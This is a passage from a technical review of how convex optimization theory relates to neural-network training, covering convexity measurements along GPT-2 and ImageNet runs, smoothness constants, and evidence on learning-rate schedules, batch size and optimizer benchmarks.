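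Tran and colleagues also tested a newer kind of proof that needs neither convexity nor smoothness. It multiplies each update by a random number drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For any differentiable loss, the expected change in the loss then equals the expected product of the unscaled update and the gradient at the new weights. In their modified GPT-2 runs, the running sum of these products fell together with the loss, while the sum of the ordinary update correlations kept rising. The agreement confirms this equality and tells us little about the geometry of GPT-2's loss, but it does show that a proof can use a quantity with the right sign.

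Even if a smooth non-convex theorem applied, it would bound the size of the gradient, which did not track the loss in these runs. While the loss kept falling, the gradient hardly shrank on GPT-2 and grew on ImageNet. In *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization*, Kim and Yun prove lower bounds on the average gradient size for several momentum methods, including Muon, and find that these can exceed the upper bounds for the same methods without momentum. By that measure momentum can look harmful, although it often speeds up training in practice.

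### A run that never takes a wrong turn

Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion from a measurement that looks almost the same. They trained each network twice with identical settings. They took the final weights w* from the first run, and during the second they computed the cosine of the angle between each minibatch gradient and w − w*, where w is the current weights. A positive cosine means that a small enough step against the gradient brings the weights closer to w*, where the second run will also end.

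The cosine was almost always positive. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was never negative and mostly stayed between 0.0075 and 0.02. For a transformer on WikiText-2, a small text dataset, it exceeded 0.05 after the second epoch. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was above 0.0018 for most of training, with rare negative values in the first epoch and near the end.

These numbers can be used in a convergence proof. If the cosine is γ and every step uses the best learning rate, each step multiplies the squared distance to w* by 1 − γ². This gives linear convergence without assuming smoothness or convexity, but the guaranteed rate is slow. At γ = 0.01, the squared distance falls by a factor of 2.7 in 10,000 steps. At γ = 0.0018, the same reduction takes about 310,000 steps, or about 60 epochs of the ImageNet run.

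The trouble is the reference point. For plain SGD, take the algebra above and set y to the run's own final weights x_T. The final distance is zero, so nothing is dropped and the inequality becomes an equality:

Σ g_t·(x_t − x_T) = ‖x_0 − x_T‖²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ‖g_t‖².

The right side is positive for every loss function, so the products must be positive on average. Only the signs at individual steps and the steadiness of the cosine give information about the loss.

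Guille-Escuret and colleagues discuss this bias. A random walk in many dimensions also always heads towards its own end point, with a cosine of about one over the square root of the number of steps left. They argue that networks differ because their cosine stays roughly constant for most of training, whereas the random walk's keeps rising. This argument is good for CIFAR-10 but weaker for ImageNet, where the cosine rose throughout, and where 0.0018 is also the value for a random walk with 310,000 steps left. The WikiText-2 result is the most convincing, since a random walk reaches 0.05 only in its last 400 steps.

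They also built two artificial problems, one convex but very noisy and one deterministic but strongly non-convex. Both produced erratic and sometimes negative cosines, so smooth cosine measurements are not guaranteed.

### The same weights with two reference points

Tran and colleagues took their reference point from an earlier run, which avoids this bias but creates a different problem. Swapping two hidden units in a network, or flipping the signs of certain weights together, leaves its output unchanged, so the network has many equally good solutions. The earlier run may have ended at a different solution from the one the new run is approaching.

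The two-weight network with loss (1 − uv)² shows how much the choice of solution can matter. At u = v = 0.9, the loss is 0.036 and the gradient is −0.342 in each weight. Measured against the solution (1, 1), the ratio of ∇f·(x − x*) to the excess loss is 1.9, which is consistent with convexity. Measured against (−1, −1), the ratio is −36, which is not. Only the chosen solution differs between the two calculations, and gradient descent converges easily from this point.

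For plain SGD with a constant learning rate, a negative ratio means that the products add up to a negative number and the run ends farther from the reference point than it began. With momentum or AdamW this is only a rough guide. We would expect a negative ratio on GPT-2 if two runs headed for different regions, but real non-convexity on the way to a shared region could equally produce one.

The loss tends to look convex when measured over shorter distances. Tran and colleagues found it locally convex between successive weights, as did an earlier study of SGD on images. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the Hessian had only a small amount of negative curvature throughout training, and that the loss always appeared convex between two possible updates from the same point. After an initial phase, the loss inside the convex hull of training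 end points was also always lower than at the end points. But the paper cites earlier work in which the loss rose sharply along the straight line from early weights to the final ones. A run can therefore look convex from step to step and among its late weights, but still violate the inequality between its start and its end.

### Smoothness constants that repeat the learning rate

Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025), in *Gluon*, tested a refined version of the (L₀, L₁) condition of Zhang and colleagues, in which each layer has its own two constants and its own norm, the measure of length. For layer i, the gradient may change by at most

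(L₀ᵢ + L₁ᵢ·‖∇ᵢf‖) × the distance that the layer's weights move.

They trained a GPT-type model with 124 million parameters for 5,000 steps with Scion, a relative of Muon that moves each layer by a fixed distance at every step. At each step they divided the change in each layer's gradient by that distance, and they fitted the two constants, L₀ and L₁, to the results. L₀ was near zero everywhere. L₁ was about 70 in the transformer blocks and 1.3 in the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. The fitted curves followed the measured ones closely.

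The recommended step length from the theorem is then 1/L₁, or about 0.014 for the blocks and 0.77 for the embedding. This run used 0.018 and 1.08, which earlier researchers had found by tuning. Riabinin and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that the theory can replace tuning.

Minibatch noise may be a simpler explanation for the fitted values. Unlike Tran and colleagues, they compared gradients from two different minibatches. If both gradients are mostly noise of the same size, their difference is about √2 times as large as either one. Dividing that difference by the fixed step length s gives L₀ = 0 and L₁ = √2/s, regardless of the shape of the loss. For the two step lengths in the run, this predicts L₁ values of 79 and 1.31, and the fitted values are 70 and 1.3. The recommended step 1/L₁ is then the step already in use, divided by √2.

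The CIFAR-10 experiment in the same paper used full-batch gradients, so minibatch noise cannot explain its results. But the step length s was fixed there too. The change between two gradients is never larger than the sum of their sizes, so whenever the gradient's size varies slowly, any function satisfies the condition with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 2/s. Training with steps half and twice as long could settle whether the measured L₁ reflects the loss or the step length. L₁ would stay near 70 if it were a property of the loss, but if it came from the step length, it would move to about 140 with the shorter steps and 35 with the longer ones.

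The paper's comparison of norms is more informative. Norms suited to each layer reduced the relative error of the fit by a factor of ten compared with the ordinary Euclidean norm. The smoothness along the path also varied considerably between layers. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026), a thesis that includes this work, argues from this variation for a separate constant for each layer. The sharpest layer can dominate a test that lumps all weights together, as the smoothness estimate of Tran and colleagues does.

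### Assumptions loose enough to hold

Another response to failed assumptions is to weaken them until networks satisfy them. Qi (2026), in *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality*, keeps the form of strong convexity but allows a fixed shortfall. In the simplest case, the condition is

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (k/2)‖y − x‖² − c,

and it implies that the excess loss is at most ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2k) + c. With c = 0 this is ordinary strong convexity and the familiar bound. A positive c admits non-convex functions, at the price of an error that a vanishing gradient cannot remove.

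The result is useful only if c can be small. In the two-weight network, if x is the origin, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero, and y is the solution (1, 1), the condition requires c to be at least 1 + k. The guaranteed excess loss is then above 1, which is worse than the loss at the origin. Closer to a solution, c can be much smaller. Qi accepts that the constants must be close to zero to be informative, and conjectures that computing the best ones for a deep network is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The experiments on six small image and text datasets are consistent with the framework, but they don't show that the constants are tight for a language model.

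Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, fit the bound of Defazio and colleagues to loss curves. They treat D, G and the lowest loss as free constants without their physical meaning, fit them on half of a run's iterations, and predict the loss on the rest. The coefficient of determination R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was at least 0.95 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, under several schedules and optimizers. Tran and colleagues found negative convexity ratios for the same two architectures, although they trained GPT-2 on different text.

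Bu and colleagues also note that the proof doesn't need full convexity. It needs the weights along the path to satisfy the convex inequality relative to the minimizer, which is a step-by-step version of the convexity ratio, and relative to one another. They cite earlier work in which SGD followed such a path, and they conclude that networks become weakly convex after a short period of training. *Universal scaling law* (2026) then treats this as an established principle and calls deep learning "convex-like". The fits don't support a claim that strong, because a formula with three adjustable constants can track a curve even if the inequality used to derive it is false.

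### Why the measurements disagree

Most of the disagreement disappears once we line up what each group compared.

| Study | Reference point | Gradient | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, convexity ratio | End point of an earlier run | Not tied to the reference point | The convex proof works, up to a factor |
| Guille-Escuret and colleagues | End point of the same run | The minibatch used for the step | Steady progress, with a built-in positive bias |
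| Riabinin and colleagues | Previous weights | A new minibatch at each step | Little, when steps have a fixed length |
| Bu and colleagues | None | None | The formula fits the curve |

The choice of norm affects the smoothness results but not the convexity ratio, because rescaling the weights changes neither g·(x − y) nor the loss. The norm changes only the D and G that go with the ratio. The optimizer matters in every row because it determines the path. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found smaller but less variable cosines with Adam than with SGD, and Adam travelled farther. Larger batches also raised the cosine, roughly in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so some of the apparent geometry comes from averaging noise.

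Measurements along a single training path can show that a proof does not apply to that run and reference point. They can also explain a finished run. If K is 0.5, and we also measure the distance to the reference point and the size of the gradients, the bound on the average loss holds for that run but is not guaranteed to hold for the next one. Another learning rate leads to different weights and possibly a different K, so comparing two schedules requires measuring K for both.

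A negative ratio at the y a researcher picked also does not show that the proof fails, because the algebra works for any y. The proof needs only one point with a low loss and a positive ratio.

### GPT-2's negative ratio and the matching curves

Schaipp and colleagues successfully used the convex bound to tune models of 124 and 210 million parameters, about the size of the GPT-2 model whose convexity ratio was negative. The noise term, which produces the sudden drop in the last-iterate bound, comes from comparing late weights with one another, while x* enters only through the distance term. Both findings can therefore be right if the convex inequality holds within the final stretch of training, where the 2026 landscape measurements look convex, but fails relative to a distant x*. The steep walls of the river valley that Wen and colleagues describe would be enough for this to happen.

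Alternatively, the inequality may fail there too, and many noisy, gradually decaying processes may happen to produce similar curves. The functional scaling law fits language-model losses without using this inequality.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training a language model of about 124 million parameters with AdamW on a warmup-stable-decay schedule, saving the weights regularly. Halfway through, they would branch off a second copy that trains on the data in a different order. They would then compute the convexity ratio, weighted by the learning rates, against three kinds of reference point: the end of the branched copy, the end of a run from a different initialization, and the saved weights of the run itself, counting only the steps after each save. The gradients should come from text that neither copy has trained on, to avoid the bias in *No Wrong Turns*.

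If the ratio is positive for the branch and the saved weights but negative for the separate initialization, GPT-2's negative value came from the choice of reference point, and convex theory fits late training up to a measurable factor. If the ratio is negative even for the saved weights, and the loss still drops when expected, the convex proof does not explain the drop. The next step would be to repeat the whole test with a cosine schedule, since the theory ranks schedules correctly only if K is about the same for both. These experiments need modest compute by current standards, as the GPT-2 runs of Tran and colleagues each took about a week on a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

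## Do learning-rate schedules chosen from theory do better in practice?

A practitioner can use the advice of convex theory without knowing why language models' loss curves resemble the ones it predicts, as long as the advice gives a lower loss than ordinary tuning with the same amount of compute. Some recent recommendations do, but the oldest do not.

### Textbook schedules

The learning rates recommended in classic analyses of SGD shrink from the first step, as either α/k or α/√k at step k. For μ-strongly convex losses, 1/(μk) guarantees an expected excess loss of order G²/(μT) for a suitable average of the weights, and no method can improve on this rate. Without strong convexity, α/√k with α near D/G guarantees about DG/√T, with an extra logarithmic factor for the last iterate. The α/√k schedule does not require knowing T in advance, and a poorly chosen α worsens the bound only by a constant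 factor.

The α/k schedule is much more fragile. If someone overestimates μ by a factor of ten on the noiseless loss ½μx², step k multiplies x by 1 − 0.1/k, so the loss falls only as T^(−0.2), and 5.5 percent of the initial loss remains after a million steps. Neural networks have directions with almost no curvature, so they have no usable μ.

The α/√k schedule avoids this failure, and the original Transformer paper used a version of it. But it lowers the learning rate long before gradient noise makes this necessary. In flat directions, progress depends on the sum of the learning rates. Over a million steps, that sum is about 2,000α for α/√k and 14α for α/k, which a constant learning rate α would reach in about 2,000 and 14 steps, respectively. In the UBC tutorial, Schmidt calls α/k terrible in practice except for one kind of linear classifier, and says α/√k has the same speed in many settings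 but is slow in all of them.

Retuning α for each run length does not solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* for the power-law model, in which the loss consists of signal still to be learned and noise not yet forgotten. If a schedule is non-increasing and its shape is fixed in absolute steps, as α/√k is, its loss over N steps cannot fall at a faster rate than N^(−s/(s+1)), which a tuned constant learning rate already achieves. For s = 1 and q = 2, this rate is N^(−0.5), while the best schedule achieves N^(−0.67). Practitioners instead use schedules that stretch with the length of the run, such as a cosine, or a constant learning rate with drops after 20 and 40 of 60 passes over ImageNet.

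### What researchers expect from theory

For his tutorial, Schmidt collected opinions on how useful optimization theory is. Ben Recht, an optimization researcher at Berkeley, is "skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything". Marta Skreta, a machine-learning researcher, worries about datasets, architectures and other hyperparameters before the optimizer. Jason Lee, a co-author of *Self-Stabilization*, encourages people to understand the existing algorithms rather than propose new ones.

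James Martens, known for the optimizer K-FAC, considers theory "still a bit relevant, but not overly so", mainly because it distinguishes training dominated by the gradient from training dominated by noise. Tasos Kyrillidis of Rice University finds that nearly every modern trick fits somewhere on the range between the two. Martin Jaggi of EPFL is pleasantly surprised that many classic optimization questions have become prominent again.

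Schmidt points out that Adam, cosine schedules, AdamW and Muon all came into wide use without a supporting proof, while several celebrated theoretical results, including optimal multi-step methods found by performance estimation, have had little effect on practice. Reviewers rejected the AdamW paper three times. According to the final review, earlier versions had lacked a theoretical justification, but many groups had since confirmed the improvement.

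Like Martens's distinction, the theoretical advice that has held up best in experiments is about how the learning rate should change rather than what its value should be.

### Transferring a tuned learning rate

In the last-iterate bound, the ratio between two schedules' best base rates doesn't depend on D or G, so someone who has tuned one schedule can calculate the base rate for another. The calculated rate for linear decay over the whole run is e^0.7 (about 2) times the best rate for a WSD schedule that decays over the last 20 percent of steps.

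Schaipp and colleagues tested this on a Llama-style model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 50,000 steps with four base learning rates and seven decay lengths. For each decay length they fitted a curve of the form A/γ + Bγ + C to the final losses and took its minimum as the best rate. The ratios between the best rates matched the calculated ratios almost perfectly. Linear decay reached a validation loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with 20 percent decay. The method partly explains the close match, because the fitted curve has the same form as the bound and four learning rates give little data for locating a minimum. The factor of two has more support from ImageNet with SGD, where linear decay at the transferred rate beat WSD without further tuning.

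*IMU-1* (2026), a report on pre-training small language models with Muon, compares WSD schedules with a cosine schedule. Its WSD runs used 55 percent of the cosine run's peak learning rate and a decay proportional to 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of the decay completed. For that shape and a decay over the last 20 percent of steps, the bound gives a peak learning rate ratio of 0.56. The WSD run and the cosine run both ended at a training loss of 3.125. The losses match less exactly than they appear to, because all the reported losses are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a low-precision format. In the same comparison, decaying over the last 10 percent of steps gave a higher loss than not decaying at all. None of the theories predicts this, so the measurements are probably too noisy to settle small differences.

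Comparing schedules at a single learning rate can make one look worse than it is, because their best rates can differ. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared cosine, linear and WSD schedules, all at the learning rate that was near-optimal for cosine. In most cases cosine and linear decay performed similarly, and both were slightly ahead of WSD. The convex bound gives the same order. Cosine's best rate is almost twice WSD's, and using it raises the WSD bound from 2.16 to about 2.6 in units of DG/√T. The bound is 2.06 for cosine and stays at 2.00 for linear decay, whose best rate is nearly the same as cosine's. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that a tuned WSD schedule is worse.

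### Extending a run

The constant phase of WSD makes it easy to extend a run. Training continues from a checkpoint saved before the decay, and the decay moves to the end of the longer run. But the best base learning rate decreases as the run gets longer, so the rate tuned for the short run is too high for the long one.

Schaipp and colleagues calculate that when a run is extended to twice its original length, the learning rate should fall to 0.525 of its old value from the point where the short run began to decay. For four times the length, the factor is 0.375. A run started from scratch at the longer length would use factors of 0.71 and 0.5, following the 1/√T rule. The extended run needs lower factors because its first part has already run at the higher rate.

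They applied these factors to models with 124 and 210 million parameters, extending runs of 50,000 steps to 100,000 and 200,000. The lower learning rates improved the validation loss by about 0.01 compared with continuing at the original rate of 0.001, and by somewhat more for the larger model. Given how fast the loss was falling, the unadjusted runs would have needed 6 percent more steps to catch up after the shorter extension and 7.25 percent more after the longer one. The loss also dropped when the learning rate did, as in the bound, but then fell more slowly than expected.

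Lengthening the decay is an alternative to lowering the constant rate. For a run of doubled length, the theory gives a decay over about 60 percent of the steps. The longer decay improved the loss even more than the lower rate did, but it leaves less of the constant phase to reuse if the run is extended again.

Ma and Chen (2026), in *WSqD*, tried to reproduce the benefit with a 213-million-parameter model on the same text collection, SlimPajama. They resumed from the checkpoint and tried new peak learning rates for the second stage, but none beat a plain WSD schedule that kept the original rate. The two experiments used similar models, so a gain of 0.01 evidently depends on details such as the length of the first run.

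Ma and Chen propose a schedule in which c, the scale of the learning rate, doesn't have to be adjusted for the horizon. It replaces the constant phase with the textbook 1/√t decay, shifted to c/√(t + T₀), where T₀ is a fixed shift that prevents very large early steps. It keeps the linear decay at the end, so the final phase still depends on the horizon. They prove that the last iterate reaches the optimal 1/√T rate with the same c at every horizon.

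The best peak learning rate for the new schedule was 0.0015 for runs of 15,000, 30,000, 45,000 and 60,000 steps, while the best rate for WSD fell as runs got longer, as the convex bound predicts. With both schedules tuned on a run of 5,000 steps that was then extended, the new schedule needed up to 10 percent less computation to reach the same loss. After tuning on 10,000 steps, its advantage at 60,000 steps was about 5 percent.

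Their theorem could not have predicted this advantage, because its constant is above 170 in units of DG/√T, taking D as the diameter of the allowed region. The constant for WSD in the last-iterate bound is 2.16. Ma and Chen did not try to make their constant small. A purely empirical schedule by Shen and co-authors also did slightly better than theirs, although the gap nearly closed at 60,000 steps. Its learning rate is proportional to t^(−0.51), with the exponent fitted to large experiments. The exponent's closeness to −½ is some of the best evidence for the 1/√T rule.

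### The best schedule in the power-law model

The convex bound leads to the same recommendation for every problem. In the functional scaling law, the best schedule depends on the exponent q, which measures how quickly the eigenvalues shrink, and on s, which is larger for easier tasks. Li and colleagues look for the schedule that minimizes the loss after N steps, with the learning rate capped for stability.

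If the learning rates add up to T over the run, the signal term is T^(−s) whatever the order of the steps. For a given T, the schedule therefore only has to minimize the noise. Let φ(τ) be the learning rate when the sum has reached τ. The number of steps is then N = ∫dτ/φ(τ), and the remaining noise is ∫K(T − τ)φ(τ)dτ, where K gives the share of old noise that training has not yet forgotten. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two integrals is smallest when φ(τ) is proportional to 1/√K(T − τ). Since K decays with the exponent 2 − 1/q, the learning rate at step k is proportional to

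(1 − k/N)^(2q−1).

The best T balances the signal term against the noise, which is then of order T^(1/q)/N. The initial learning rate scales as T/N, or N^(−(s−1+1/q)/(s+1/q)). If s is above 1 − 1/q, this rate shrinks as runs get longer, so the cap eventually has no effect and the learning rate should decay from the start. If s is below 1 − 1/q, the formula gives initial rates that grow with run length, which would make training unstable. The best schedule then stays at the cap for most of the run and follows the same power-law decay at the end, much like WSD.

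For q = 1.25, the decay exponent is 1.5 and the threshold is s = 0.2. For a task with s = 0.47, the learning rate should decay from the first step. For a task with s = 0.1, a constant phase followed by decay is best. The share of steps spent in the decay shrinks as N^(−0.083), so it falls by about 17 percent when the run is ten times longer.

Luo and co-authors had already fitted the multi-power law to loss curves from language-model pre-training and searched numerically for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. That schedule keeps the learning rate constant, then decays it approximately as (1 − x)^1.5. The multi-power law is nearly the same formula as the functional scaling law, so similar optimal schedules are to be expected, although Li and colleagues regard the similarity as agreement with their theory. The fit does add an estimate of q for language models.

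Other measurements do not fit this picture well. If q is 1.25, a long constant phase requires s to be below 0.2, and the excess loss then falls more slowly than N^(−0.2). The scaling law that Schaipp and colleagues used to judge their improvements has an exponent of −0.37 in the amount of data. If the learning rate decays from the start, the model's rate is N^(−sq/(sq+1)), so an exponent of 0.37 corresponds to s = 0.47, well inside the range where the constant phase should disappear. The initial learning rate should also shrink only as N^(−0.21), whereas Shen and co-authors' exponent suggests 1/√T. These figures come from different models and depend on fitted constants, so they do not refute the theory, but no single pair of exponents can reproduce all of them.

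Li and colleagues used two kinds of neural network to test the predicted effect of difficulty. In both, they held the learning rate constant and then decayed it linearly, varying the share of steps spent on the decay.

- Small networks learned a function on a circle. For a smooth target, decay from the start gave the lowest loss. For a rougher and harder target, the best decay took up half the steps. Each result is an average over 32 runs.
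- ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-100 images for five epochs. When the task was only to separate animals from everything else, decay right after warmup was best. With all 100 classes, the best decay took up 40 percent of the steps. Each result is an average over three runs.

Both results go in the predicted direction, but the main experiments used the same peak learning rate for every decay length, 0.1 for the small networks and 0.2 for ResNet-18. A shorter decay raises the sum of the learning rates, so it also compensates for a peak that is too low. In the convex bound too, if the base rate is below its best value, the best decay can be shorter than the whole run, even though linear decay from the start is best after full tuning. Retuning the peak for each decay length would separate this explanation from the predicted one.

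### Linear decay or 1 − √x

Researchers disagree about the best shape for learning-rate decay. Defazio and colleagues recommend linear decay, which did best on average across the machine-learning tasks they tested. Bergsma and colleagues (2025) found that linear decay to zero was best for language models once they had tuned the peak learning rate. For the cooldown of a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, Hägele and colleagues prefer 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of the cooldown completed. This shape falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

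Convex theory is compatible with both positions, because they concern different lengths of decay. The last-iterate bound gives these values for each shape at its best base learning rate, in units of DG/√T:

| Shape of the decay | Decay over the whole run | Decay over the last 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| 1 − √x | 2.01 | 2.13 |
| (1 − x)^1.5 | 2.04 | 2.15 |

Linear decay is slightly better than 1 − √x when the decay spans the whole run, but slightly worse when the decay is short. A short decay starts from a learning rate far above that of a whole-run linear schedule at the same step, and 1 − √x closes this gap faster than linear decay does. Halfway through the last 20 percent of the run, the learning rate in units of D/(G√T) is 0.10 for the whole-run linear schedule, 0.16 for WSD with 1 − √x, and 0.26 for WSD with linear decay.

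The bounds for linear decay and 1 − √x differ too little to prove which schedule is better, because the bound for linear decay is about twice its true worst case. In Schaipp and colleagues' experiment, an 8 percent difference in the bound corresponded to a difference of 0.0125 in the loss. At that ratio, the 1.6 percent difference between the two short decays would correspond to a difference of less than 0.003 in the loss.

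The functional scaling law also predicts nearly equal results for linear decay and 1 − √x. Both approach zero in proportion to 1 − x near the end of the run. Li and colleagues prove that a schedule whose final decay is proportional to (1 − x)^p reaches the best convergence rate if p is above q − 1. Linear decay and 1 − √x therefore reach it for every q below 2, and cosine does for every q below 3. In very long runs with q = 1.25 and decay from the start, the noise term is 7 percent above its minimum for linear decay and 4 percent for 1 − √x. With the base rate retuned for a task with s = 0.47, the excess loss is only 2 percent above its minimum for linear decay and 1 percent for 1 − √x.

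The theories also roughly agree about (1 − x)^1.5. It is optimal in the power-law model with q = 1.25. Its convex bound is only about 2 percent higher than that of linear decay when the decay spans the whole run, and lies between the bounds of the other two shapes when the decay is short.

Measurements at large scale are rare. *WSM* (2025) took a checkpoint of the language model Ling-lite, already trained on 7 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 billion with several decay shapes. The 1 − √x decay gave the best benchmark scores. The decay covered only about 1.4 percent of the tokens, and for such a short decay the convex bound for 1 − √x is about 2 percent lower than for linear decay. Benchmark scores measure the loss only indirectly, so the result agrees with the bound on which decay is better, but not on the size of the difference.

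### Batch size

The learning rate also has to change with the batch size. Since a batch of B examples divides the gradient noise by B, the condition under which the descent lemma guarantees progress for SGD becomes

η < (2/L) / (1 + σ²/(B‖∇f‖²)).

Suppose the noise σ² is 1,000 times the squared gradient.

| Batch size | Largest learning rate with the guarantee | Compared with a batch of 1 |
|---|---|---|
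| 1 | 0.0020/L | 1 |
| 100 | 0.18/L | 91 times |
| 10,000 | 1.82/L | 910 times |

As the batch grows from 1 to 100 examples, the permitted learning rate grows almost in proportion, which is the linear scaling rule that practitioners had found by experiment. From 100 to 10,000 examples, the permitted rate grows only tenfold, because it cannot exceed 2/L. A batch of 10,000 therefore allows an eleventh as much progress per example as a batch of one. Growth slows at a batch of around 1,000, where the permitted rate is half its maximum.

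The gradient shrinks during training while the noise often does not, so the turning point moves to larger batches as a run proceeds. Schmidt derives a rule for choosing the batch size from this. With a learning rate of 1/L, SGD quickly reaches an error of order σ²/B, so a batch size of order σ²/ε reaches an error ε with the least computation. Longer runs aim for smaller errors, so they should use larger batches.

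The formula predicts how the learning rate should change with batch size better than it predicts the learning rate itself, because L is not known in advance and, at the edge of stability, the sharpness depends on the learning rate the formula is supposed to determine. Practitioners can use it to scale a learning rate that worked at one batch size to another, as long as the batch size stays well below the turning point.

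### Contests between tuned algorithms

The tests described so far mostly compare schedules for one optimizer. AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, compares whole training algorithms by how long they take to reach a validation target on the same hardware. Its external-tuning track lets an algorithm try several hyperparameter settings on each task, while its self-tuning track requires one configuration for all tasks.

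The first contest involved about 4,000 training runs. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), Distributed Shampoo, an optimizer that rescales whole weight matrices, won the external-tuning track. In the self-tuning track, only schedule-free AdamW beat the baseline, training about 8 percent faster on average.

Schedule-free AdamW is the clearest case of an idea from convex theory that won a practical contest. In that theory, the guarantee for an average of the weights holds with a constant learning rate, while a good guarantee for the final weights requires the rate to decay. Schedule-free methods therefore keep two sequences of weights during training. One sequence, z, takes ordinary steps, and the other, x, is the running average of z. Each gradient is computed at a point between them, (1 − β)x + βz. The final model is x, and the number of training steps doesn't have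 to be set in advance.

*How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) compares schedule-free Adam with methods such as Prodigy, which estimates the distance D during the run to set the learning rate. Schedule-free Adam reached the target on seven of the eight tasks, while none of the other algorithms reached it on more than five. So on these tasks, the theoretical idea of averaging helped more than trying to compute the theoretical learning rate directly.

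*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from the next round, which had 13 entries and nine tasks, including a new language-modelling task. Schedule-free AdamW again came first, but it reached the target on only six tasks. The second-placed entry was nominally a newer method, AdEMAMix, but in effect it was a well-tuned AdamW, because its extra mechanism had a warmup of 500,000 steps and no task ran for more than 113,000. The schedule-free entry also needed a repair that no convergence bound suggests. Networks with batch normalization store statistics of their activations, and the earlier version had collected them at the weights used for gradients instead of at the averaged weights used for evaluation.

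Kasimbeg and colleagues also measured how much tuning matters by testing 100 hyperparameter settings for each of four algorithms. The learning rate was always one of the two most important hyperparameters. For NAdamW, a variant of AdamW with Nesterov momentum, the best learning rates for two speech-recognition networks hardly overlapped, even though both networks trained on the same dataset. The best single NAdamW setting kept 65.5 percent of the average speed score achieved by tuning separately for each task, and the best single Muon setting kept 47 percent. Schedule-free AdamW was not part of this test, but Schmidt notes that it still needs a search for its base learning rate and momentum.

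### Rankings of optimizers and current practice

Large comparisons of optimizers for language models rank them differently, as two summarized by Kasimbeg and colleagues show. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Muon did best on shorter runs, but SOAP and Kron, two other methods that rescale whole matrices, overtook it on longer ones. With large batches, the matrix-based methods consistently beat those that rescale single weights. Semenov and colleagues found instead that AdEMAMix and MARS, which rely on heavy momentum or reduced gradient noise, did particularly well with large batches. Schmidt adds that the speed-ups in the first comparison were smaller than the methods' inventors had claimed and decreased with model size.

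No existing convergence bound would have predicted these results. The last-iterate bound of Defazio and colleagues covers SGD and has the same value for any optimizer with the same D and G. The non-convex bounds on gradient size can be worse for momentum methods than for methods without momentum.

Developers of large language models have changed their schedules, mainly for convenience. Ma and Chen list GPT-3, LLaMA and Llama 3 among the models trained with a cosine schedule. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains the later move to warmup-stable-decay (WSD) by its flexibility, since developers can begin the decay whenever they want to finish training. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper on the functional scaling law names DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as models trained with WSD. The convex analysis of WSD appeared only after developers had adopted the schedule.

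WSD also has a practical drawback. *Through the River* (2025) points out that someone has to start the decay by hand, and that the loss barely changes during the constant phase, so developers cannot easily judge how good the final model will be. The paper uses this to argue for schedule-free methods in language-model training.

### What to take from a bound

For someone choosing a learning-rate schedule today, the evidence supports using convergence theory for relative quantities and leaving the rest to tuning.

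| What theory provides | Use it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How the best learning rate changes with the horizon | Yes, roughly as 1/√T | A fitted exponent of −0.51, and a falling best rate for WSD; the gain from adjusting extended runs varied between studies |
| The ratio between the best rates of two schedules | Yes | A factor of about two between WSD and cosine or linear decay, for AdamW on text and SGD on images |
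| Decay at the end of the run | Yes | Loss drops in language models, image classifiers and simple convex problems; linear and 1 − √x differ by only 1 or 2 percent in theory |
| The absolute learning rate | No | D and G are unknown, the sharpness depends on the learning rate, and the best ranges for two tasks may hardly overlap |
| The final loss | No | Constants between 2 and 170 for similar schedules, and a measured exponent nearer −0.37 than −0.5 |
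| The ranking of optimizers | No | Measured rankings change with run length, batch size and tuning |
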